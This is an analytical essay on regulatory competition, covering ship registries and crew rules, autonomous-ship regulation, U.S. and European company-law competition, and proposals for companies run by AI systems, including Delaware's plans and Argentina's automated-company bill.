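Norwegian companies' tonnage in the international register fell by 60% between 1990 and 2006, and foreign companies made up part of the difference. Once Norway's competitors offered similar crew rules, owners no longer had a reason to prefer Norway for its rules and could choose on tax, fees and service. Deutsche Flagge's *Subsidies • fees*, for example, advertises a 100% deduction of wage tax, cheap certificates and no annual registration fee. Norway ended up much like East and West after both had dropped their rule, although it would presumably have lost still more ships if it had kept its own rule.

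### Trade between a country's own ports

The ordinary register in the table kept its stricter crew terms, and its tonnage still grew by 63% between 1989 and 2006, although the number of ships fell. It lists mostly smaller ships working in Norwegian waters. Norway largely excluded ships in the international register from this trade, so an owner who wanted to carry goods along the Norwegian coast could not avoid the crew rule by choosing that register.

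Shipping between a country's own ports is called *cabotage*, and in 2018 the charity Seafarers' Rights International counted 91 countries with laws restricting it. The best-known example is the United States, where only US-flagged ships may carry cargo from one American port to another. On these ships the master and the other officers must be citizens, and so must at least three-quarters of the remaining crew. An owner who registered a ship in Liberia instead would save on wages but lose the right to carry cargo between American ports.

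The same crew rule covers US-flagged ships in both domestic and foreign trade. Owners in foreign trade can avoid it by changing flag, but those in domestic trade cannot, because the route decides which law applies. US-flagged ships carry practically all cargo in domestic trade but less than 2% of American seaborne foreign trade, and many of those still in foreign trade depend on federal payments or on cargo the government reserves for them.

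The rule survived, but US-flagged ships were expensive to run. The US Maritime Administration's *Comparison of U.S. and Foreign-Flag Operating Costs* (2011) found that running a US-flagged ship in foreign trade cost about 2.7 times as much as running a foreign one, and that the crew cost about five times as much. Customers can't hire a foreign ship for a domestic voyage, but they can send goods by road, rail or pipeline, or buy from abroad. The fleet of large ocean-going ships in American domestic trade shrank from 193 in 2000 to about 100 in 2018. Not all of this can be blamed on the crew rule, because the law also requires the ships to be built in American shipyards, which charge several times the world price.

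Governments that protect domestic crews also face pressure over which ships the rule covers. Norwegian unions told Draper (2018), in *How the slump in the offshore oil industry hit Norwegian seafarers*, that ships from the international register were working on the main coastal route although the law did not allow it. News in English, a Norwegian news site, described a proposal to let international ferries on routes of at least 175 nautical miles switch to the international register. The ferry company Color Line was expected to replace about 700 workers if the proposal passed. Norway also refunds taxes to shipping companies to keep its seafarers employed. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Decision 051/26/COL* (2026) prolonged its approval of that scheme, which covers ships in both registers.

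### Why safety standards fell less than crew rules

Competition between registries might have weakened safety rules as it had weakened crew nationality rules. Maintenance, training and rest cost money, and a registry that earns fees from every ship has a reason to overlook faults. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its entire cargo of more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. The damage fell on France, which had not chosen the registry.

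Fourteen European maritime authorities responded with the Paris Memorandum of 1982, which set up *port state control* across the region. Inspectors board foreign ships that enter their ports, check them against international treaties, and detain a ship with serious faults until the owner fixes them. They apply the treaties even to ships whose flag state has not ratified them, so owners can't escape a treaty's standards by registering in a country outside it. They inspect ships more often if the flag has a poor record. A detained ship earns nothing, so a cheap flag can become expensive. Other regions later made similar agreements.

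Inspectors under the Paris Memorandum detained ships after more than 9% of inspections in 2000 and about 4% between 2022 and 2024. The fall suggests that ships improved, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the authorities changed in 2011 how they select ships.

Inspectors enforce standards set by treaties. The convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), adopted in 1978, sets minimum qualifications and hours of rest. The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, covers employment contracts, living conditions and the right to a paid journey home. Neither treaty requires seafarers to have a particular nationality.

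Governments tried to agree on a minimum national link between ships and their flag states. A 1986 UN convention on ship registration would have required a real link through national ownership or national crews. According to a research paper for the Bundestag (2017), the German parliament, it would also have required either that the owning company have its seat or main place of business in the flag state, or that a national of that state take part in owning or running the ship. Too few countries ratified the convention for it to come into force.

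Ports could enforce competence standards regardless of sailors' nationality, because a well-trained Filipino officer keeps a French beach as safe as a well-trained French one does. Few port states had a comparable reason to enforce another country's preference for its own workers. Similarly, if governments come to regard a human decision-maker mainly as a means to safety, they may accept software that meets the safety standard. A floor would then protect that standard but not the requirement for a human.

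Private companies enforce much of this system. *Classification societies* survey ships and certify that their structure and machinery meet technical rules. Many flag states also have them do the government's inspections. For ships in Denmark's second register, the Danish Maritime Authority fully delegates approval, survey and certification to ten societies. The shipowner pays the society, which is an obvious conflict of interest, but a society's reputation for leniency puts its clients at risk of more inspections in port. Insurers also have money at stake. A group of mutual insurers covers the liabilities of about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and a ship that loses its classification will usually lose its cover.

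At a conference in Oslo in 1948, the International Transport Workers' Federation decided to boycott ships flying flags of convenience. The boycott could not restore national crew rules, but the threat that dockworkers would refuse to handle a ship persuaded many owners to sign agreements on wages and conditions. The unions were not entirely consistent. From 1983 the main Norwegian seafarers' union ran a hiring office in Manila, where Filipinos who paid it fees could get jobs on Norwegian ships without provoking a boycott.

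Elizabeth DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006) argues that these pressures worked because they excluded ships from something their owners needed, such as a port or a market, so registries had to raise their standards to keep their customers. In DeSombre's account, open registries improved but stopped short of the standards of the strictest traditional flags, so the result was neither a race to the bottom nor a race to the top. Alderton and Winchester's *Globalisation and De-regulation in the Maritime Industry* (2002) compared how well flag states regulated their ships and found large differences among the open registries, with newer ones tending to do worse than established ones. This may be because established registries have a reputation to lose, while new ones still have to attract owners.

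The largest open registries now appear to perform well by the usual measures. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each had at most one negative indicator out of 19, as did China, Greece and Japan. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners, but it relies partly on port inspection records, which its members don't control.

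### False flags and the sanctions-evading fleet

A growing number of tankers do not fit this picture. Since Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, hundreds of mostly old tankers have carried oil for Russia, Iran and Venezuela, often with unclear ownership and doubtful insurance. Some change flag repeatedly, and Marina Civil's *UNCTAD*, a summary of the UN body's 2025 review, reports that this flag-hopping sped up in 2024. Other tankers claim a flag they have no right to fly. When American forces seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela in December 2025, Guyana's maritime authority said the ship was falsely flying the Guyanese flag.

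Port state control works poorly on these ships because they rarely need to enter a strict port. They can load in Russia and unload in a country that does not enforce the sanctions. European governments sometimes stop them at sea. In April 2025 Estonia's navy stopped the tanker *Kiwala* on its way to a Russian port, and inspectors found dozens of faults. Estonia let the ship leave about two weeks later, after its operator had dealt with the faults.

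How much this counts against DeSombre's conclusion depends partly on the size of the sanctions-evading fleet. Estimates range from several hundred ships to well over a thousand. UNCTAD counts about 62,000 ships above 1,000 gross tons, so the fleet is perhaps 1% to 3% of ships that large, though a much larger share of tankers. Most shipowners still need European, American or Japanese ports and ordinary insurance, so they must still meet the minimum standards.

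Small registries that knowingly accept ships others have expelled are a better example of regulatory competition than forged flags, since no government lowers a rule to attract a ship with a forged flag. Some large registries have become stricter. In August 2025 Panama said it would stop registering oil tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. ISL found that Panama's tonnage fell by 3.9% from 2024 to 2025, while Liberia's and Malta's grew by more than 6%. A registry can lose business by being strict, though Panama's losses may have other causes.

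According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, is preparing non-binding guidelines on ship registration, partly to deal with fraud. Competition over crew rules may continue. Marina Civil mentions reports that the United States, which has kept its citizen-crew rule so far, is considering an international register in the US Virgin Islands.

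### How few people may run a ship

Shipowners can now largely choose the nationality of their crews, but they can't freely choose the crew's size. Before a ship sails, its flag state issues a *minimum safe manning document*, which lists how many officers and sailors the ship must carry and what qualifications they need. The owner proposes the numbers and the flag state approves them. IMO principles list what the flag state should consider, such as the ship's size, its equipment and the length of its voyages, but they set no fixed number, so one flag state can approve a smaller crew than another would.

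Rest rules indirectly limit how small a crew can be. The STCW convention requires at least 77 hours of rest in any seven days, which leaves at most 91 for work. Keeping watch around the clock at sea takes 168 hours a week, so two officers can just cover it, with 14 hours left between them for all other work. Some small ships sail with only a master and one other officer to keep watch. In its *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* (2004), Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that a third of the groundings it examined involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. It wanted ships over 500 gross tons to carry at least a master and two watchkeeping officers, but international rules still contain no such minimum.

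Crew size has probably been a weaker reason to change flag than crew nationality. If a ship has a crew of 20 on equal pay, moving to a flag that accepts 19 saves the owner 5% of the wage bill, while replacing all 20 with people who earn a third as much saves 67%. A ship with nobody aboard would change this calculation, because the owner would save nearly all the cost of a crew at sea, as well as the space and equipment needed to house them.

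The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea limits a flag state's freedom to set crew rules. The state must ensure that each ship is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. The drafters assumed that these would be humans and that they would be on board. With the arrival of autonomous ships, governments have had to decide which of those assumptions to keep.

In May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Under the code, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene. The master may work from a *remote operations centre* on land, but should be on the ship if other people are aboard. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time.

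Software can make most of the moment-to-moment decisions, including how to avoid a collision. The master can override the software and should approve the voyage plan and any changes before the navigation system uses them. However, a flag state may waive the chapter that contains the approval rule, depending on how the ship operates. The requirement for a human master is in a different part of the code, among the principles that apply to every autonomous ship.

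The code, which is voluntary for now, took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) reports that governments expect to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Until then, they will collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary code. The committee ran out of time in May to plan how to collect it and postponed that work to its December 2026 session.

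A flag state that wanted to attract owners of autonomous ships would therefore have several years before a binding rule applied. It would still have to consider whether other countries' ports would admit the ships. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that one government reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. Few owners would want a ship that could sail only between ports willing to accept it without a master.

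Small registries show little sign so far of leading the move to autonomous ships. In the papers on trials before the committee, Russia reported on autonomous ships under its own flag, and Japan on tests with four ships and two remote centres. Neither country runs a flag of convenience. The Cook Islands does, and it complained that the draft gave too little weight to the human element and asked what would happen to seafarers from developing countries. This is not what we would expect if small jurisdictions have most to gain by dropping a rule first, as argued earlier. But the technology is young, and countries that build ships or navigation systems have their own reasons to test it early. Open registries may be waiting for customers to ask for it.

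If flag states do compete, it will more likely be over how many ships one master can command. The code's chapters on human oversight and manning set no maximum. A remote centre that runs several ships needs a separate manning document for each, and every flag state involved must approve the centre's plan for keeping watch. But each document only has to satisfy the flag state that issues it. If one flag state allowed a master to supervise two ships at once and another allowed ten, an owner with ten ships would need five masters on duty under the first flag and one under the second. Both flag states would still be following the rule that every ship must have a human master. The committee also decided that the code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks.

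Emergencies are one practical limit on how many ships a master can oversee. Under the code, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of a ship when an emergency alarm sounds and keep control until the emergency is over. A master with ten ships could do that for one of them, but a storm or a failed satellite link might affect several at once.

Remote command could also revive the old competition over wages. The master could work in a different country from both the owner and the flag state. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* lists this possibility among the issues for governments to consider. Under the code, the flag state or an organisation it recognises must certify the remote centre for each ship the centre operates, and remote operators must be at least as well qualified as the STCW convention requires.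 Neither condition concerns nationality, so an owner could keep a reputable flag and still hire the master wherever qualified officers' wages are lowest.

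## What did competition for company charters do to the rules?

A company can change its legal home even more easily than a ship can change its flag. States compete to be companies' legal home, and this rivalry is called *charter competition*, after the *charter*, a company's founding document. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, explains that a listed company needs the approval of its board and its shareholders to move. It then typically merges into a subsidiary it has set up in the new state. The move changes the law that governs the company's *internal affairs*, the dealings among its shareholders, directors and officers. That law includes the rule that a director must be human, so the history of charters is more direct evidence about the rule's future than the history of shipping.

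Delaware has about a million residents and is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts 2.29 million companies and other legal entities in the state, which brought the state $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news site, and it helps Delaware manage without a sales tax. The state caps each company's annual payment at $250,000, which keeps the burden on any one company light.

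### New Jersey loses its lead

New Jersey was the first state to earn large sums from charters. From the late 1880s it let companies own shares in other companies, which most states did not allow, and Standard Oil and U.S. Steel registered there. *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (Kahan and Kamar, 2002) cites an 1894 legal treatise for the observation that leaving company law to the states was pushing some of them to loosen it.

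Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899 and charged companies less. In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey's governor and the president-elect, signed seven laws that restricted holding companies and mergers. Companies increasingly registered in Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions within a few years but never regained its lead. Scholars dispute how much the 1913 laws contributed to Delaware's rise.

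All four links of the chain appear here, but the sequence began when New Jersey tightened its rule while a neighbour kept a looser one. Companies moved their charters, New Jersey lost fees, and it gave up the stricter rule. It failed to win the companies back, as we would expect from the example of East and West when a state reacts too late.

### Managers and investors

William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the federal agency that regulates the stock market, began the modern debate in 1974. He argued that managers decide where a company registers, so a state that wants the fees will favour managers over shareholders. He proposed federal minimum standards as a remedy.

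Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if a state's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for the shares of companies registered there. Those companies would find it harder to raise money and would be cheaper for a rival to take over, so their managers would have a reason to choose a state whose law investors liked. Roberta Romano later defended this view with data and called the competition the "genius" of American corporate law.

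Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, agree with Cary about some areas of corporate law. They expect competition to fail on rules that shift a lot of money or power from shareholders to managers, such as those on hostile takeovers, but not on every issue. Kahan thinks the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Prominent defenders of competition also believe that managers regularly choose takeover defences that lower their company's value.

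Both camps judge the law mainly by what it does for shareholders, and investors' vigilance would do little for anyone else. Suppose a company whose board was software earned more by treating its customers worse. Its share price would rise, and the pressure Winter described would push other companies towards the state that allowed such boards.

### Does Delaware law make companies more valuable?

Researchers have tried to settle the argument by measuring what Delaware law is worth to shareholders. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) compared companies from 1981 to 1996 by *Tobin's Q*, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. After allowing for differences in size, industry and profitability, Daines found that Delaware companies were about 5% more valuable. For a company worth $1 billion, that would be $50 million, in return for a tax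 of roughly $150,000 a year at the time.

Bebchuk and colleagues doubted that Delaware law caused the gap in value. Daines's estimate of the gap jumped from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992, and they could think of no change in the law large enough to explain that. They also asked why so many companies would register elsewhere if registering in Delaware raised a company's value by 5%. Companies that pass up such an easy gain probably differ from the others in some way, such as the quality of their managers, and that difference might explain the gap.

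Later studies mostly failed to reproduce the effect. *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2004) found it only among small companies between 1991 and 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no effect in any year from 1991 to 2002. *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (Francis, 2015) reported evidence suggesting that registering in Delaware lowers a company's value.

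Another method is to watch share prices when a company announces a move, nearly always to Delaware in these studies. Kahan reports that prices rose by about 1%. But companies often announce other plans at the same time, and harmful moves may rarely reach the data because shareholders can vote down a move that they expect to cost them money. To avoid these problems, Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns studied mergers. Assets come under Delaware law when a Delaware company absorbs a company from another state, and leave it when the reverse happens. Investors' returns were statistically indistinguishable in the two cases.

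Nevada is a harder test of Winter's view, because in 2001 it exempted directors and officers from most personal liability. In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, Eldar (2017) found no convincing evidence that registering there lowers share prices. These results suggest that charter competition has had little effect on shareholders' wealth.

Researchers also disagree about whether favouring managers attracts companies. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that states with more anti-takeover laws kept more of their home companies, while California, which had none, kept relatively few. Ofer Eldar and Lorenzo Magnolfi found that companies tended to avoid states with strong anti-takeover laws. Kahan wonders why these laws would matter, since a board can usually fend off a bidder without them by threatening to issue cheap shares to all the other shareholders.

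### Why most states did not compete

To see what other states could gain by competing with Delaware, Kahan and Kamar calculated the annual tax that each state would collect from a typical listed company that did no business there. Delaware would have collected $150,000, Georgia $5,000, Nevada $85 and Texas nothing. Nevada, by many accounts Delaware's leading competitor, had attracted about 200 listed companies from other states, and their annual report fees brought in at most $17,000 a year.

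A state that seriously tried to compete would also have met resistance at home. Delaware's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury, is a large part of the state's appeal. Most states would have to amend their constitutions to create such a court, and lawyers who represent plaintiffs would object to losing the jury. Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani explain the lack of competition differently. They argue that trying would be futile because Delaware could quickly copy any improvement a rival made to its own law.

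For most of the past century, companies moved to Delaware, but the states they left lost little and did little about it. This fits Carruthers and Lamoreaux's view that regulatory races are rare. However, a state can give itself a financial reason to compete by changing its taxes. In 2003, Nevada raised its maximum annual tax on companies from $85 to $11,100. Kahan estimates that Nevada has about 6% to 7% of the companies that register outside their home state.

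Familiarity affects the choice of state as well as the choice of legal form. Brian Broughman, Jesse Fried and Darian Ibrahim found that start-ups backed by venture capital tend to register where their investors already know the law. The quality of a state's courts had no visible effect on the choice.

### Minimum capital in Europe

Delaware offers a whole body of law and a respected court, so it is hard to say which rule draws a company there. The effect of a single rule is easier to see in Europe, where founders went abroad mainly to escape one requirement. Many European countries tried to protect creditors by making founders put a minimum sum into a company before the law would shield them from its debts, but Britain required almost nothing.

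For a long time most founders on the Continent could not use this, because their own courts tied a company to the country where it really operated. In 1999 the European Court of Justice undermined that principle in a case about Centros, a British company whose Danish owners wanted to trade only in Denmark. Denmark had refused to register a branch, arguing that the owners were avoiding the Danish minimum capital of 200,000 kroner. The court ruled for the owners. By late 2003 two more rulings had made clear that a company could register in one member state and operate entirely in another, even if its only purpose was to avoid a capital rule.

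Becht, Mayer and Wagner (2008), in *Where do firms incorporate?*, measured what followed, using data on more than two million companies registered in Britain. They classed a company as foreign if its directors lived abroad. An average of 146 companies a year from each EU country registered in Britain between 1997 and 1999, rising to 671 a year between 2003 and 2006. In the later period, more than 67,000 companies from EU countries registered there, including over 41,000 from Germany.

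Several findings suggest that the capital rule was the cause. Becht and colleagues found no similar surge from countries outside the reach of the rulings. Within the EU, the increase was larger from countries with high minimum capital or high fees, while slow procedures and extra paperwork made no measurable difference. A founder needed €38,500 to set up a private company in Austria, including €3,500 in fees, compared with a total of €427 in Britain. The country where the company operated generally still governed its tax and insolvency, so registering in Britain changed little else.

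Some founders who registered companies in Britain could not have afforded to form one in their own country, so that country did not lose a company. Countries also kept their existing companies, because leaving usually meant dissolving the company and paying tax.

Germany and the Netherlands then changed their rules. In 2008 Germany created a form of company that founders can start with one euro. The company must set aside a quarter of its yearly profit until it has €25,000, the minimum capital for an ordinary German private company. Like Norway with its second ship register, Germany kept the old rule and added a looser alternative. The Netherlands abolished its minimum capital for private companies in 2012. Both governments cited competition from British company law as a reason in their consultation papers.

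France is a less clear example. It abolished its €7,500 minimum capital requirement in August 2003, before the last of the three rulings and most of the departures, and it wanted to encourage small businesses. This looks more like a separate reform than a response to losing companies. In the Paris area, the share of new private companies that started with less than the old minimum rose from under 2% to 31% in a year. French registrations in Britain grew much more slowly than German ones.

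The evidence for the second link, that companies moved because of the rule, is stronger here than in any American case. The fourth link holds for Germany and the Netherlands, which acted after losing the most companies. The first link is weaker, because Britain did not adopt its rules to attract anyone and already made it cheap to form a company before foreigners could easily do so there.

The third link is unusual because EU law forbids the kind of annual tax that Delaware charges, so Germany lost no such revenue when companies registered in Britain. Becht and colleagues think governments minded losing control over companies on their own territory, and were embarrassed that small businesses found domestic registration so expensive. A government may therefore drop a rule to keep companies under its law even when they pay it nothing for being registered there.

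### Trusts that never end

In a trust, a trustee manages property for other people, such as the founder's grandchildren. American states traditionally limited how long most trusts could last, to roughly the lifetime of someone alive at the start plus 21 years. A new federal tax in 1986 made that limit expensive for rich families. They could put a certain sum into a trust free of the new tax, and later generations could then benefit without further federal transfer tax for as long as the trust lasted. A state that abolished the limit could offer them a trust that lasted for ever.

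In *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach used reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal regulators to measure how trust assets moved when states abolished the limit on how long a trust can last. Up to 2003, a state that abolished the limit gained about $6 billion in trust assets on average, a 20% increase, which implies that roughly $100 billion moved in all. States that abolished the limit but taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere gained nothing.

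The successful states therefore collected no income tax on the money they attracted. Local banks and lawyers earned the fees, so they had good reason to lobby for the change. This weakens Kahan and Kamar's argument that states have little reason to compete, because legal and financial business was reason enough here. Trusts are good evidence for the first two links. Many states dropped the limit, which is consistent with the fourth link, but the totals don't show that the later states had lost business to the earlier ones. Much of the cost fell on the federal treasury, just as most of the harm in the East and West example fell on people in neither state.

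### Texas and Nevada challenge Delaware

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had granted to Elon Musk. Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June, and other companies began to leave Delaware. *DExit One Year Later*, an article by Foley & Lardner, a law firm whose partners helped write the new Texas law, describes how rival states responded. Texas opened a specialist business court in September 2024. In 2025 the state wrote protection for directors' good-faith decisions into law and let companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before suing on the company's behalf. Nevada also revised its law.

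Delaware responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. It protects deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from most lawsuits if the company follows set procedures, and it limits the records that shareholders can demand before they sue. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026.

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, mostly for Texas or Nevada, and five that moved in. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, so Senate Bill 21 has not stopped the departures. They are still a small share of the roughly 3,600 listed American companies of that size. According to Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?*, more than half of all listed companies are incorporated in Delaware. If that holds for companies of this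 size, fewer than 2% of those in Delaware have left.

Most new companies still choose Delaware. Its share of sizeable American stock market debuts fell to 77% in 2025 and recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. But its share by value in those six months was only 7%, because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, registered in Texas.

The Division of Corporations' own figures show growth in everything except revenue.

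| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and other entities (millions) | 2.07 | 2.16 | 2.29 |
| New entities formed | 298,165 | 289,810 | 334,461 |
| Revenue, fiscal year ($ millions) | 2,058.5 | 2,006.5 | 2,050.4 |

The departures can't explain the flat revenue. Even if all 33 companies had paid the maximum of $250,000, Delaware would have lost $8.25 million a year, or 0.4% of the total. The state expected $13.6 million more from the growth in the number of corporations in 2025 alone. Rick Geisenberger, a former Delaware finance secretary, still found the figures worrying and told a state panel that two flat years during a strong stock market were unprecedented.

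Most of the companies that have proposed leaving had a founder or large shareholder in control. Michael Dell, for example, held 78% of the votes when Dell moved to Texas in June 2026. In six of the twelve departures in the first half of 2026, one shareholder held more than a third of the votes, the threshold for control in Senate Bill 21. The largest companies to leave cited less legal exposure for directors among their reasons, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit*.

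This resembles Cary's account of insiders choosing the law that suits them. But ExxonMobil, which has no dominant shareholder, won 71% of the vote for its move to Texas. The company, a successor to Standard Oil, had been registered in New Jersey since the nineteenth century. Shareholders sometimes refuse such moves. At Archer Aviation, an aircraft maker, only 31% backed one.

All four links appear in this episode, though the third is weak because Delaware has lost so little. By mid-2025, three months after Senate Bill 21, its net loss since the Musk ruling was only 11 large companies. Like West in the example, Delaware changed its law in response to the threat of departures, before it could know how many there would be. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* argued that history made an exodus less likely than the bill's supporters said. Delaware's judges had developed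 the rules that the bill relaxed, which suggests that the state gave up a standard it would otherwise have kept.

Kahan predicted that more states might start to compete if their politics changed, but political change could also make Texas less keen to compete. In November 2026 Texans elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa. According to a Bloomberg column in Newsday, *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), the technology magnates who want company law to favour insiders will lose influence there.

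Delaware depends on charters far more than Texas does, so it has more reason to keep looking for new customers. Its secretary of state has already pointed to the fees the state could earn from a proposed type of company run by AI agents, Spotlight Delaware reported.

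## Are jurisdictions now competing to host companies run by AI?

Delaware requires directors to be human only in corporations, the form that most listed companies use. Even a corporation can use its founding document to give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". Most new businesses in the state are *limited liability companies* (LLCs), which need no board. An LLC's owners, called members, sign an *operating agreement* that can set up management in almost any way they like, and the manager may be another company.

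An *AI-managed company*, in which an AI system makes the business decisions instead of a human, may therefore need no new law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. The shop is an experiment, and the people who set it up can presumably switch Luna off. Lawyers disagree about whether a company could lawfully exist if nobody could switch off the AI running it.

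### A company with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to leave software in sole control of an LLC:

1. A founder forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company is a legal person, so it could own property, make contracts and sue. The program would decide when it did these things, although the program would not become a legal person. The program could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

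The third step is the doubtful one, because many states have adopted a model statute that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that LLC statutes do not offer software this route to legal personhood. A judge might well side with Scherer, since the 90-day period is obviously meant to give a dead owner's heirs time to take over. Bayern also proposed a fallback, in which the founder forms two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both.

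The first two steps are less controversial and are enough for most purposes. An owner who wants software to run a business can remain the LLC's member and agree to follow the program's decisions. An ordinary LLC in the owner's home state allows this, so the owner has little reason to register in another state.

### Could a government forbid it?

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, treated Bayern's idea as a danger, arguing that companies with no human controller would have their greatest advantage in crime because nobody can imprison them and they can copy themselves. They could also hire people for physical tasks, and those people might never learn that software was paying them.

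A ban seems the obvious answer, but LoPucki thought that no government could make one work, for four reasons:

- Software can already lawfully control LLCs and most other kinds of company in most countries.
- A company can change its place of registration quickly and easily.
- Governments, especially in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they register.
- Jurisdictions compete for registrations, so a company that dislikes one regulator can choose another.

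LoPucki expected this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

The first reason rests partly on Bayern's reading of the statutes, which is still disputed. If that reading is right, states can hardly compete to drop the human-decision requirement for LLCs, because there isn't one. A state that added one would, like New Jersey in 1913, risk losing companies to neighbours that had not.

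The second reason is sound for registration, because a company with one owner, or none, has hardly anyone to persuade before it moves. It is less so for doing business, because American states generally require a company from elsewhere to register with them too if it operates on their territory. A state could make a named human controller a condition of that registration, although the Constitution limits how far it can obstruct trade between states.

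On the third, American governments lack information about who controls these companies largely because they choose not to require it. Congress did require it in 2021, when it passed the Corporate Transparency Act, under which most small companies had to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so most of the companies the law had covered no longer have to report.

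LoPucki's fourth reason still holds despite the finding that most states don't compete for charters, because a single willing jurisdiction would be enough to defeat a ban that depended on the place of registration. Banks might offer a way round this by enforcing rules on companies, just as ports could enforce shipping standards that flag states neglected. A federal rule that took effect in 2018 made American banks identify at least one individual with significant responsibility for managing a company before opening an account for it. Software-run companies might avoid banks by using digital currencies, but they would still need suppliers and customers willing to accept such payments.

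LoPucki's argument is persuasive when applied to a ban that one state imposes on the companies it registers, but much weaker against a national rule that covers any company that banks or trades in the country.

### Laws for companies governed by software

Several states had already passed laws for companies partly governed by software. They wrote them for *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), groups that pool money under rules written into programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Members usually vote with digital tokens, and the program carries out the result. If a DAO has no legal form, a court may treat its members as partners who are each personally liable for its debts. In 2023 a federal judge in California let such a claim go ahead.

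Vermont created a form of LLC for blockchain businesses in 2018. Wyoming passed a law specifically for DAOs in 2021, followed by Tennessee in 2022, Utah in 2023 and New Hampshire in 2024. As first enacted, Wyoming's law let founders choose whether members or an algorithm would manage the company, provided that someone could still update the program. Tennessee's law closely resembled Wyoming's, while Utah's drew on a model law written by an international group of lawyers and technologists. The Marshall Islands, already a popular place to register foreign ships, passed a DAO law in 2022.

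These states were clearly watching one another, and some wanted to attract the industry, so this was a mild form of regulatory competition. But the order in which they acted fits copying as well as a race, as it did when the LLC spread. None of the five had been a leading home for such businesses and then started losing them to a neighbour.

The laws also gave companies less freedom than the publicity suggested. American CryptoFed, the first DAO that Wyoming registered, planned to issue two digital tokens. Wyoming's recognition of the company had no effect on federal law, and the federal securities regulator moved to block the tokens.

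Most DAOs carry out the votes of human members, so these DAO statutes barely address whether a machine may make decisions itself. Quinn notes that Delaware's proposal differs because it would specifically allow AI agents to serve as managers.

### Argentina retreats

In 2026 Javier Milei's government in Argentina asked Congress to replace the country's 1972 company law. The bill would introduce the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company, which Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) described as a business that operates through AI systems and needs no employees. The bill would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) that operate wholly or partly on their own.

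Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the plan in the Senate on 24 June. He said there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics asked who would be liable for such a company's actions and how the state would supervise it. They also raised concerns about money laundering and jobs (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until August, when the government's allies revived the debate in committee.

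By 20 August the government had conceded the main point. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that an automated company would need a responsible person. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded that this ruled out a company with no human involvement.

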